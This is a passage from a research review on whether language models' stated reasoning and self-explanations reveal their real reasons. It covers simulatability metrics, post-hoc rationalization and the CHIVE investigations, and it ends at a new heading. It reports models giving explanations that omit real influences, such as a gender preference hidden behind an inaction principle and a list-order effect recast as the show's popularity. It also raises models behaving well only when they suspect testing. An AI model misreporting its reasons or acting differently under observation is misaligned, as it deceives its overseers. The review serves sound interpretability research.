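Researchers can check these methods on a model whose reasoning is known to be post hoc. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained such a model from OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle: rearranging a string of 0s and 1s so that they alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected region in a grid. Each of the 5,000 training prompts per puzzle type included the correct answer and asked for "plausible reasoning" leading to it. The model learned to write full solutions to problems whose answers it already had.

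Their main test, called Necessity, compares the probability of the answer with the reasoning, p, and without it, p₀:

Necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀).

A Necessity score near 1 means the answer becomes very improbable without the reasoning, and a score near 0 means the reasoning makes little difference. As training progressed, the model's scores fell relative to the baseline on all three puzzles, so the test detected the change.

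But this case was easy to detect because the model could copy the answer from the prompt even after the researchers removed the reasoning. A model that has settled on an answer by itself might be harder to catch. The trained model's reasons also weren't necessarily false, since the researchers had trained it on correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that Necessity can detect unneeded reasoning, but not that it can detect false reasons.

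The formula can also give the same score whether the reasoning mattered a lot or hardly at all. The score is 0.5 if removing the reasoning lowers the probability of an answer from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, but also if the probability falls only from 99 percent to about 97 percent.

Developers sometimes produce this kind of reasoning on purpose. They have many questions with known answers but few written solutions, so they give a model the question and the answer and ask it to fill in the steps. They then train other models on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much seeing the answer shapes this text by calculating how much more predictable it makes each next token.

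Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made its reasoning share fewer words with the answer, but made its choice of tokens depend more on the answer. The reasoning looked more independent even though it relied more on the answer, which is a reason not to judge rationalization by how a text reads. Asking the model to outline the types of steps first, such as planning, inference and checking, reduced both the word overlap and the dependence of token choice on the answer.

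### Does an early answer mean that the reasons are false?

A model's stated reasons may be true even if a probe can predict its answer before it writes any reasoning. One of Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions describes a soldier speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima in 1945. A model could recognize the problem as it reads the sentence and then write that iPhones didn't exist in 1945. A probe would detect the answer early, and truncating the reasoning wouldn't change the answer, but the explanation would be correct. The researchers offer some support for this possibility. When they translated the probes' directions into words, they often found general concepts such as "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no".

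A model can also change an early answer. On the anachronism questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 14 percent of the answers, but replacing it with a similar argument for the wrong answer changed 52 to 78 percent. Cox and colleagues describe these early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning later reasoning can overturn them.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked such changes in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe, made the model answer immediately, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text so far indicated an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the first two methods found the answer long before Gemini could find it in the text. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together,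 especially for DeepSeek-R1.

They also found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. The doubts written in these responses therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, at least across the whole response. It was less clear whether each shift happened at the same point as the backtracking or realization.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model continues it without revealing an answer it is already confident in. But if the remaining text checks that answer, it may be unnecessary without being false. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that many chains of thought contain both useful and unnecessary parts. The model's provisional answer changes for a while, then settles, often in a single step, and later steps don't affect it. Stopping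 there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy.

Some answers read from a model's activations early in its reasoning may not show that it has solved the problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) warns that, in mathematics, a common tool for these readings may detect commitment to a particular answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

Early answers and unfaithful reasons don't always occur together. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models were most likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning when they strongly favored it from the start, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when their initial preference was weak. A confident model may have good reasons and state them, so an early answer alone doesn't show that the stated reasons are false. Researchers need further evidence,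 such as a change in the model's standard of comparison when they reverse the question.

### Where reasoning changes the answer

Reasoning has the most influence on a model's answer when the model can't solve the problem without it. The first row below comes from tests that Liu and colleagues ran to choose their puzzles, and the other rows come from Cox and colleagues.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
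|---|---|---|---|
| Date calculations | Qwen3-4B | 15% | 93% |
| Logical deduction | Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% |
| Sports plausibility | Gemma 2 9B | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Anachronisms | Gemma 2 9B | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social judgments | Gemma 2 9B | 89.8% | 88.6% |

Even on problems that need reasoning, much of the reasoning a model writes out can be unnecessary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for math questions had minimal effect on the models' answers. The essay adds that such findings may not apply to the newest commercial models, whose full chains of thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish.

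Problems also become easier as models improve. Lanham and colleagues' results suggest that larger models can answer more questions without written reasoning. If so, the reasoning they write will affect fewer of their answers.

The social judgments are the most worrying case in the table. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 2 percent of those answers in any of Cox and colleagues' five models. The written reasoning therefore almost never determined the answer on this task, though the reasons may be good and may even match what led the model to its answer. Someone who asks why an action is unacceptable usually wants to weigh the reasons, and often has no known correct answer to check them against.

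## Scoring explanations by how well they predict behavior

A reader who can't check a model's answer can still check its explanation against the model's other answers. Suppose a model says an act is wrong because it deceives somebody. If that is the real reason, the model should object to similar deceptions, and it should object less to the original act if the person already knows the truth. The reader can describe both cases to the model and see how it answers.

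### Fitting one answer and predicting the next

Philosophers of science have long argued about how much a test like this adds. A theory accommodates data if its author built it to fit them, and it predicts data if it was built without them and fits anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same claim about the last toss, but the second person seems far more believable. The first person needed no method to recite results they had already seen, but the probability of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method.

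In a chapter of his book, Lipton argued that a theory often deserves more credit for data it predicted than for data it was built to fit, because authors who already know the data have a motive to fudge the theory until it fits. The theory might then fit because it is true or because its author was ingenious, and outsiders often can't tell which.

The economist John Maynard Keynes disagreed, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that any extra support comes from that reason. The philosopher Colin Howson gave an example in which accommodation works well. A statistician draws many tickets from an urn and uses them to estimate the proportion of black tickets in it. The draws strongly support her estimate even though she built it to fit them.

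The urn example works because many draws leave only a narrow range of reasonable estimates. A single answer from a language model is compatible with many explanations, and the model can often argue just as well for the opposite answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the two loan applicants. A post-hoc rationale always fits its answer, and so does a chain of thought if the model settled on the answer first. An explanation's fit with its own answer is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Correctly predicting the model's later answers is stronger evidence, because the model can't have fitted the explanation to answers it hadn't yet given.

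### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read a model's explanation can infer the model's answers to related questions.

In the main example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that BLTs contain bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, yet it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

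The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Other language models read the explanation and write related questions.
3. A simulator decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. The researchers discard questions for which it implies none.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.

Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the simulator's inference matches the model's answer. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because its implications are more varied. Generality matters because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question could still have perfect precision.

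Simulators fill gaps in an explanation with ordinary human knowledge, which can unfairly lower a model's score. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores. The simulator will predict a yes when the model is asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, but the model will answer no, which is consistent with its explanation.

Chen and colleagues used two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, and Stanford Human Preference involves judging which of two replies people preferred. The simulators were people for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the preference task.

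| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc rationale | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Human preference | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chains of thought were no more precise overall than post-hoc rationales, even though only a chain of thought can affect the answer. The measure does detect bad explanations, since precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent when the researchers made models argue for answers they had rejected.

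Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. For each question, they compared four explanations, one of each kind from each model, and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another). Different raters' scores correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings weren't just noise. They conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more precise.

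The precision scores were noisy too. The researchers wrote ten new questions for each StrategyQA explanation but could use only about six, so a single mismatch lowered an explanation's precision by about 17 points. Such noise makes any real correlation look weaker. It could easily hide a modest correlation, but it would have to weaken a strong one enormously to produce a correlation of 0.02.

### Why the score needs a baseline

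A precision of 80 percent doesn't show that an explanation helped. Someone flipping a coin would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, and someone who knew the model's original answer might do better by assuming that similar questions get the same answer. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well simulators would do without the explanations.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already described this problem and another in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In their test, the simulator predicts the model's answer to the original question, so an explanation can give the answer away, which they call leakage. They estimated that people's own explanations leaked the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

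They handle both problems by subtracting the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it, and they calculate this gain separately for explanations that leak the model's answer and those that don't. An explanation leaks the answer if the simulator can work it out from the explanation without seeing the question. The final score is the unweighted average of the two groups' gains.

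Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70 to 95 percent, while the other 20 lower it from 65 to 60 percent. The overall gain is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 5 = 19 points, but the adjusted score is only (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 points. Most of the apparent benefit came from the explanations that leaked the answer.

Having the simulator predict the model's answer to a different question largely removes leakage, because an explanation of one answer doesn't normally state another. But the researcher still needs to know how well the simulator would have done without the explanation.

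Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combine new questions with such a baseline. They wanted a test that would still work on newer models, which they say have increasingly learned to ignore planted hints. (Simple hints did still work on all eleven models in the October 2026 study that included Claude Opus 4.8.) Their measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

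NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, its mistakes fall from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions. That is a 30 percent reduction, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

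This is a net figure, so the explanations could have corrected nine mistakes and caused none, or corrected 14 and caused five. The score becomes unstable when the baseline is high, since a rise from 98 to 98.6 percent also counts as 30 percent.

### Predicting decisions about patients, employees and pedestrians

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of real or realistic cases, from which the model has to predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas in which a car must kill one group of pedestrians or another.

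The second question in each pair usually describes another case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features. Using existing cases avoids the medically impossible patients that artificial edits can produce. Five language models acted as simulators. They received the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, with or without the explanation.

Explanations helped for every model. The table shows a selection.

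| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, more capable models did not consistently do better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest, perhaps only because its decisions were easier to describe.

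No explanation could have brought every score to 100 percent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a simulator that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent, compared with the 35.6 percent they measured. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. This randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

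Some of the gain came from correcting a bias in the simulators. Without an explanation, they often predicted that the model would change its answer when it didn't. One simulator, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut the rate to 18.2 percent. If the answer stayed the same in about 63 percent of pairs, this correction would account for the simulator's entire gain of 10.9 points.

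An explanation can legitimately correct this bias by citing features that both cases share. It might also correct the bias just by making the original answer seem well supported, which would lead a simulator to expect the same answer again. Mayne and colleagues have some evidence against this second possibility, since models' own explanations helped slightly more than those from other models.

Better simulators gained less accuracy. The three weaker ones improved by about 11 or 12 points, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were already right almost 80 percent of the time, improved by only about 5. The NSG for those two models was about 23 percent, compared with 33 to 36 percent for the others. An even more capable simulator might gain even less.

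### When explanations mislead every simulator

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five simulators that read it make the wrong prediction. Among the ten models for which they list results, the rate of such cases ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B. A model that answers inconsistently will produce some of these cases even if its explanations are honest.

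In the income task, changing education or occupation raised the rate of highly misleading explanations, while changing race, sex or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant information. If models mainly hid embarrassing influences, their explanations should mislead most often when the two cases differ in traits such as race or sex. The result is therefore evidence against a general habit of hiding bias, though not very strong evidence, because race and sex may have had too little influence on these answers for models to have much to hide.

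Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where average NSG was 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes. For all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models, explanations of moral choices made predictions significantly worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 percent.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that going straight would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. According to Mayne and colleagues, its explanations never mentioned gender.

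A preference for sparing women fits both choices, while the principle of inaction fits only the first. Each choice was a single response, so one reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on the same dilemma. The principle is the more respectable explanation, and someone who saw only the first dilemma would have had no reason to doubt it.

### What people learn from the explanations

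The simulators in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. Participants saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, with or without its explanation, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question.

Explanations raised readers' accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. For these readers, the explanations did much more to create a feeling of understanding than to improve predictions.

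Details that sounded relevant misled some participants. In one example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous. Participants did better when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question.

Language models in the same study appeared to gain much more from explanations, about 15 points for the stronger simulator and 31 for the weaker one, but these figures are hard to compare with the human ones. On one type of follow-up question, the weaker simulator's accuracy without explanations was 40.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. The simulators could decline to predict, and declining probably counted as a mistake, so part of their gain may have come from declining less often. The language model's predictions also matched people's only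 about 60 percent of the time, so whether an explanation helps a model is a poor indicator of whether it will help a person.

The kind of explanation can matter too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three small models on questions about short passages. Seeing a model's chain of thought raised a simulator's rate of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while a post-hoc rationale raised it by only 3 to 4. Much of the benefit came from information about the passage, since Llama 3 8B's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2.

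That study also included explanations that only named the sentence with the most influence on the answer, which the researchers found by altering the passage. These explanations raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the most influential evidence as a fluent explanation, accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

### Explaining surprising behavior

Karvonen and colleagues reached a much less favorable result by studying behavior that nobody expected. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses language models to investigate another model in four steps:

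1. Sample: the model under study responds 30 times to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Screen: a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
3. Investigate: the second model proposes possible causes and tests them by editing the prompt 5 to 15 times. After each edit, it measures how often the behavior still occurs.
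4. Verify: a judge model checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

One case involved a computer function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the parameter names, it multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min", so the values 10 and 2 produce whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B usually traced these steps correctly but then claimed that the results ran from 2 to 9.

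Renaming the two inputs "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Other names had intermediate effects. For example, "upper" and "lower" produced the error about 57 percent of the time. Removing the rest of the program made little difference. With a comment explaining what the two inputs did, the error rate was still 73 percent. The names evidently misled the model, even though its response already contained the correct calculation.

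In another case, a satisfying explanation left out the dull effect of list order. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and explained in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to choose it just as often there.

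The investigations also produce test questions for self-explanations. Each question is whether a particular edit would substantially change how often a behavior occurs. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. The researchers leave out edits with effects in between. Edits that had little effect make good test questions because they seemed promising enough for the investigator to try.

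Karvonen and colleagues gave these questions to five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each simulator the original conversation, either alone or with the model's explanation of its behavior. Explanations from the untrained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the simulators' predictions.

Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help either. For Gemma 3 27B, Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with any of three tools. One tool describes internal activity in words. Its descriptions often included both the edited feature and the behavior, but they explicitly connected the two as cause and effect in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit changed the behavior.

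### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Models did much better after training on CHIVE's results. Karvonen and colleagues showed each model its own earlier conversation, described an edit to the prompt, and trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether the edit would change its behavior. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 such questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

They then tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one set of prompts, the models judged whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly, and the prompt included the user's own opinion. The other set contained MMLU questions with cues such as a professor's answer. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. In each cell of the table, the first number is how often the model said yes when removing the hint would change its answer, and the second is how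 often it said yes when removing the hint would not.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, predicting from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU cue | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU cue | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

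Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, so its answers were uninformative. Training made it better than Claude Opus 4.8 at recognizing the influence of a user's opinion, but it still gave many false alarms on MMLU. Qwen3.5-397B gave few false alarms but still missed most of the hints that had changed its answer. On new CHIVE questions, both trained models came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8.

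Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The targets were CHIVE's own reports, which list possible causes and the experiments that support or refute them. The resulting explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they described specific effects of prompt edits with confidence and were often wrong. When asked about Reddit posts, the trained Qwen3-8B blamed the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where it had mattered and 82 percent of those where it hadn't. It had learned to write something that resembled a careful causal explanation without learning when that explanation was true. (Counterfactual Simulation Training, a separate method, trains the chain of thought to be predictive.)

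Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a trained model was using privileged access to its own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 examples of questions about Qwen's behavior, then repeated the test with questions about Llama's. If privileged access helped, each model should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could, but neither did.

The models could therefore have improved by learning general patterns in the target's behavior, which an outsider can learn equally well. Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but they tested only hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this advantage may be fragile, or that a model may need more training before it can use inside information across such varied behavior.

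### Why the two studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from every model they tested improved predictions, while Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the explanations of untrained models. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. Qwen3-8B's explanations removed 29 percent of simulators' mistakes in Mayne's study and none in Karvonen's. The model reasoned before answering in Mayne's study but not in Karvonen's main experiments, which may partly explain the gap.

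Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks explain the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues mostly asked models for a yes-or-no decision about a short description, such as a patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol. The two cases differed only in those features, so an explanation that named a few of them had a good chance of including one that mattered. In van Fraassen's terms, the true explanation was usually in the set of candidates. To explain its mistake about randomNum, a model would have to think of the names of the inputs, which people rarely blame for arithmetic mistakes.

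Selection probably affects the results too. CHIVE keeps only behavior that surprised another capable model, which favors cases where the obvious explanation fails, so its results may not generalize well to routine decisions. But each run of 4,714 prompts produced more than a thousand usable investigations, so surprising behavior wasn't especially rare in these models.

The simulators also started with different information. In the first study, they saw only a yes or no from the model, so its explanation was their only source of information about how it had weighed the facts. CHIVE's simulators could read the model's whole response, which might already contain most of the information in its explanation. The greater ability of CHIVE's simulators can't account for the result, because the weaker ones among them didn't benefit from the untrained models' explanations either.

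Researchers could separate these possibilities by running CHIVE on a random sample of ordinary behavior. If explanations helped there, their earlier failure to help was probably due to the selection of surprising cases. If they still didn't help, the open-ended tasks or the longer transcripts would be a more likely cause.

For now, self-explanations seem most useful for predicting routine decisions that depend on a few known facts. The evidence is much weaker for surprising answers, which are often the ones people want explained. Someone who can rerun the model would do better to edit the prompt and look at the result, as CHIVE does. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this isn't possible for the hardest questions. For example, if a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, there may be no simple edit that would reveal this.

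## Whether a predictive explanation gives the model's real reasons

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without giving the reason for them. Suppose a model approves loans for people who live in certain neighborhoods, and most people with steady jobs live there. If the model's explanation for an approval is that the applicant has a steady job, readers will usually predict its next decision correctly, but the explanation will still be false.

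### Simulators that already know the answer

A simulator might ignore the explanation and guess from its own knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in four language models with at most 15 billion parameters. Each had to predict the labels that a separate text classifier would assign, such as a person's profession from a short biography. The simulators saw examples of the classifier's labels, with or without explanations. Some explanations listed concepts or influential words, and others were reasons written by another language model. None was a self-explanation, but the simulators had the same job as in tests of self-explanations.

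The classifier had mislabeled half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. Yet on several datasets, simulators that saw only the task description and the possible labels scored above 70 percent. They must have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its answers. Explanations raised scores only a little for three of the four simulators and not at all for the fourth.

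The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the simulator's score. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered only academic words such as "professor" as evidence against "dentist". The simulator scored 71.2 percent with both. Explanations helped most on hard distinctions, such as anger versus annoyance.

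Researchers sometimes hide the labels' names so that simulators have to use the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that, in this setup, an explanation that only revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon" beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

These results are a serious problem for raw accuracy scores, but less so for scores that subtract a baseline. A simulator that ignores explanations makes the same predictions with and without them, so its gain is zero. When Mayne and colleagues subtracted such a baseline, explanations still raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, so they must have changed at least that share of the predictions. When a simulator ignores explanations, the gain is therefore more likely to understate their usefulness than to overstate it. The hidden-label result is harder to dismiss, because there the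 gain was real but came from information about the task. A self-explanation could likewise help a weak simulator by supplying medical facts it lacked.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, have the model itself, rather than an outside simulator, generate other inputs that fit its explanation. Their measure, SCSuff, uses these inputs to estimate whether the explanation contains enough information to account for the output. For example, if a model says it chose a nurse because of experience, it should make the same choice for the other experienced candidates it generates. They found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that a model's size and accuracy had little to do with how sufficient its explanations were. They also proved that sufficiency can depend on the range of inputs, so an explanation might account for decisions about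 typical candidates but not unusual ones.

### Predicting, narrating and explaining

Wang argues that predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it are separate achievements that need separate evidence. The argument is about models that explain human decisions, but much of it also applies to models that explain their own answers.

Wang's hardest case is reasoning that contributes to the prediction. Researchers have trained models to write out reasoning about people's risky choices, rewarding them for correct predictions. Wang accepts that this is stronger evidence than a plausible story added afterward, but thinks the reasoning could still be a rationalization fitted to the outcome. For example, someone might turn down a gamble because they hate losing money, looked only at the worst outcome, or followed a rule of thumb, and all three explanations predict the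 same refusal.

Wang would therefore credit a model with an explanation only if researchers state what the explanation is supposed to be right about, such as a person's sensitivity to losses. Their evidence must also distinguish it from a story anyone could have written after seeing the choice, and the test must suit the claim. For example, tracking a person's gaze can test a claim about attention but not one about moral principles. That credit would cover only the kinds of tasks and people tested.

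A defender of predictive scoring can accept all this, because a well-chosen prediction provides the evidence Wang wants. Swapping the genders of two nursing candidates distinguishes "she has more experience" from "she is a woman" as the reason for the model's choice, since the two explanations predict different answers after the swap. But most questions don't distinguish between competing explanations. If a false explanation makes the same predictions as the true one on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, it will score 90 percent when the true one scores 100.

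The value of a predictive score therefore depends on how researchers choose the questions. Mayne and colleagues did not choose their pairs of cases to distinguish between particular explanations. CHIVE's edits come closer to Wang's standard because each one tests a specific cause.

### Right about the answers, wrong about the computation

Van Fraassen, who devised the bad-lot argument, also held that science can succeed without true theories of what nobody can observe. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he called a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. He thought that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. On this view, a perfect predictive score would show that an explanation fits the model's answers, but not that it correctly describes what happened inside the model.

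Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 is that it carries the 1. Someone who believed this would correctly predict 95, along with every other sum that the model gets right. The explanation would therefore have an excellent predictive score, even though the researchers did not find that procedure in the model.

The objection is much weaker for claims about which parts of the input affect the answer. "Gender made no difference" is a claim about the model's answers, including those it would give to questions nobody has asked. If it held for every possible input, it would be true. The remaining difficulty, a common one, is that researchers can test only some inputs.

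*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It tests whether the features that eight models cite are necessary or sufficient for their answers, and it acknowledges that the resulting scores do not recover the models' internal computations. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. They require a faithful explanation to be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified account whose parts correspond to real causes inside the model.

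*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more broadly that developers score what models write about their own processing against targets that an unfaithful account can also meet. A chain of thought is scored on whether it reaches the right answer. A natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in words, is scored on how well the activity can be reconstructed from the description. Predicting behavior is a better target than getting the right answer, because a false claim about what an answer depended on will produce a wrong prediction on some input. But an explanation can predict behavior and still misdescribe the computation, as the addition example shows.

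Whether people overseeing a model need to know its real reasons depends on what they have to predict. A hospital that uses a model only on patients like those it was tested on can rely on the tests, whatever happens inside the model. Tests help less when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, an example given by Karvonen and colleagues. That explanation and a more flattering one make the same predictions until the testing stops, so only evidence from inside the model might show which is right before then.

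Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not offer enough assurance where even one failure would be unacceptable, because the scores are averages over questions that gave models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

### Swapping the explanations

Perhaps any plausible explanation would help a simulator, no matter who wrote it. An explanation that mentions cholesterol, for example, might just remind the simulator what matters in heart disease.

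Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The simulators also came from other families. The table shows NSG, the net share of the simulators' mistakes that explanations removed, for the top three models in each family. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Share of the gain that remained |
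|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations did better than an outsider's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Simulators in this study made about 28 mistakes per 100 predictions without explanations, so the advantage is roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100. An outsider who had only the question and the answer could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. By Wang's standard, only the remaining tenth is evidence that models' explanations contain something an outsider couldn't have written.

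The other nine-tenths could still be true. Models that learned from similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so Claude's explanation of a diagnosis could also be accurate for GPT-5.2. This is more likely when the explanations come only from models that gave the same answer. A better test would use only follow-up questions that the two models answer differently. A shared explanation can't predict both answers correctly, so if a model's own explanation contains information specific to that model, it should predict that model's answers clearly better than the other model's explanation does.

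The small advantage has several possible sources. Most of the models could draw on reasoning they had already written, which the outside models had not seen. The Gemma 3 models don't write out such reasoning, yet they still had an advantage of 1.7 points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of introspection. But a model's general beliefs could produce the same result. If a model overrates the importance of cholesterol, it will give it too much weight in its decisions and mention it too often in its explanations. The explanations would then predict the decisions even if the model had no information about how it had made them.

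### What people know about their own reasons

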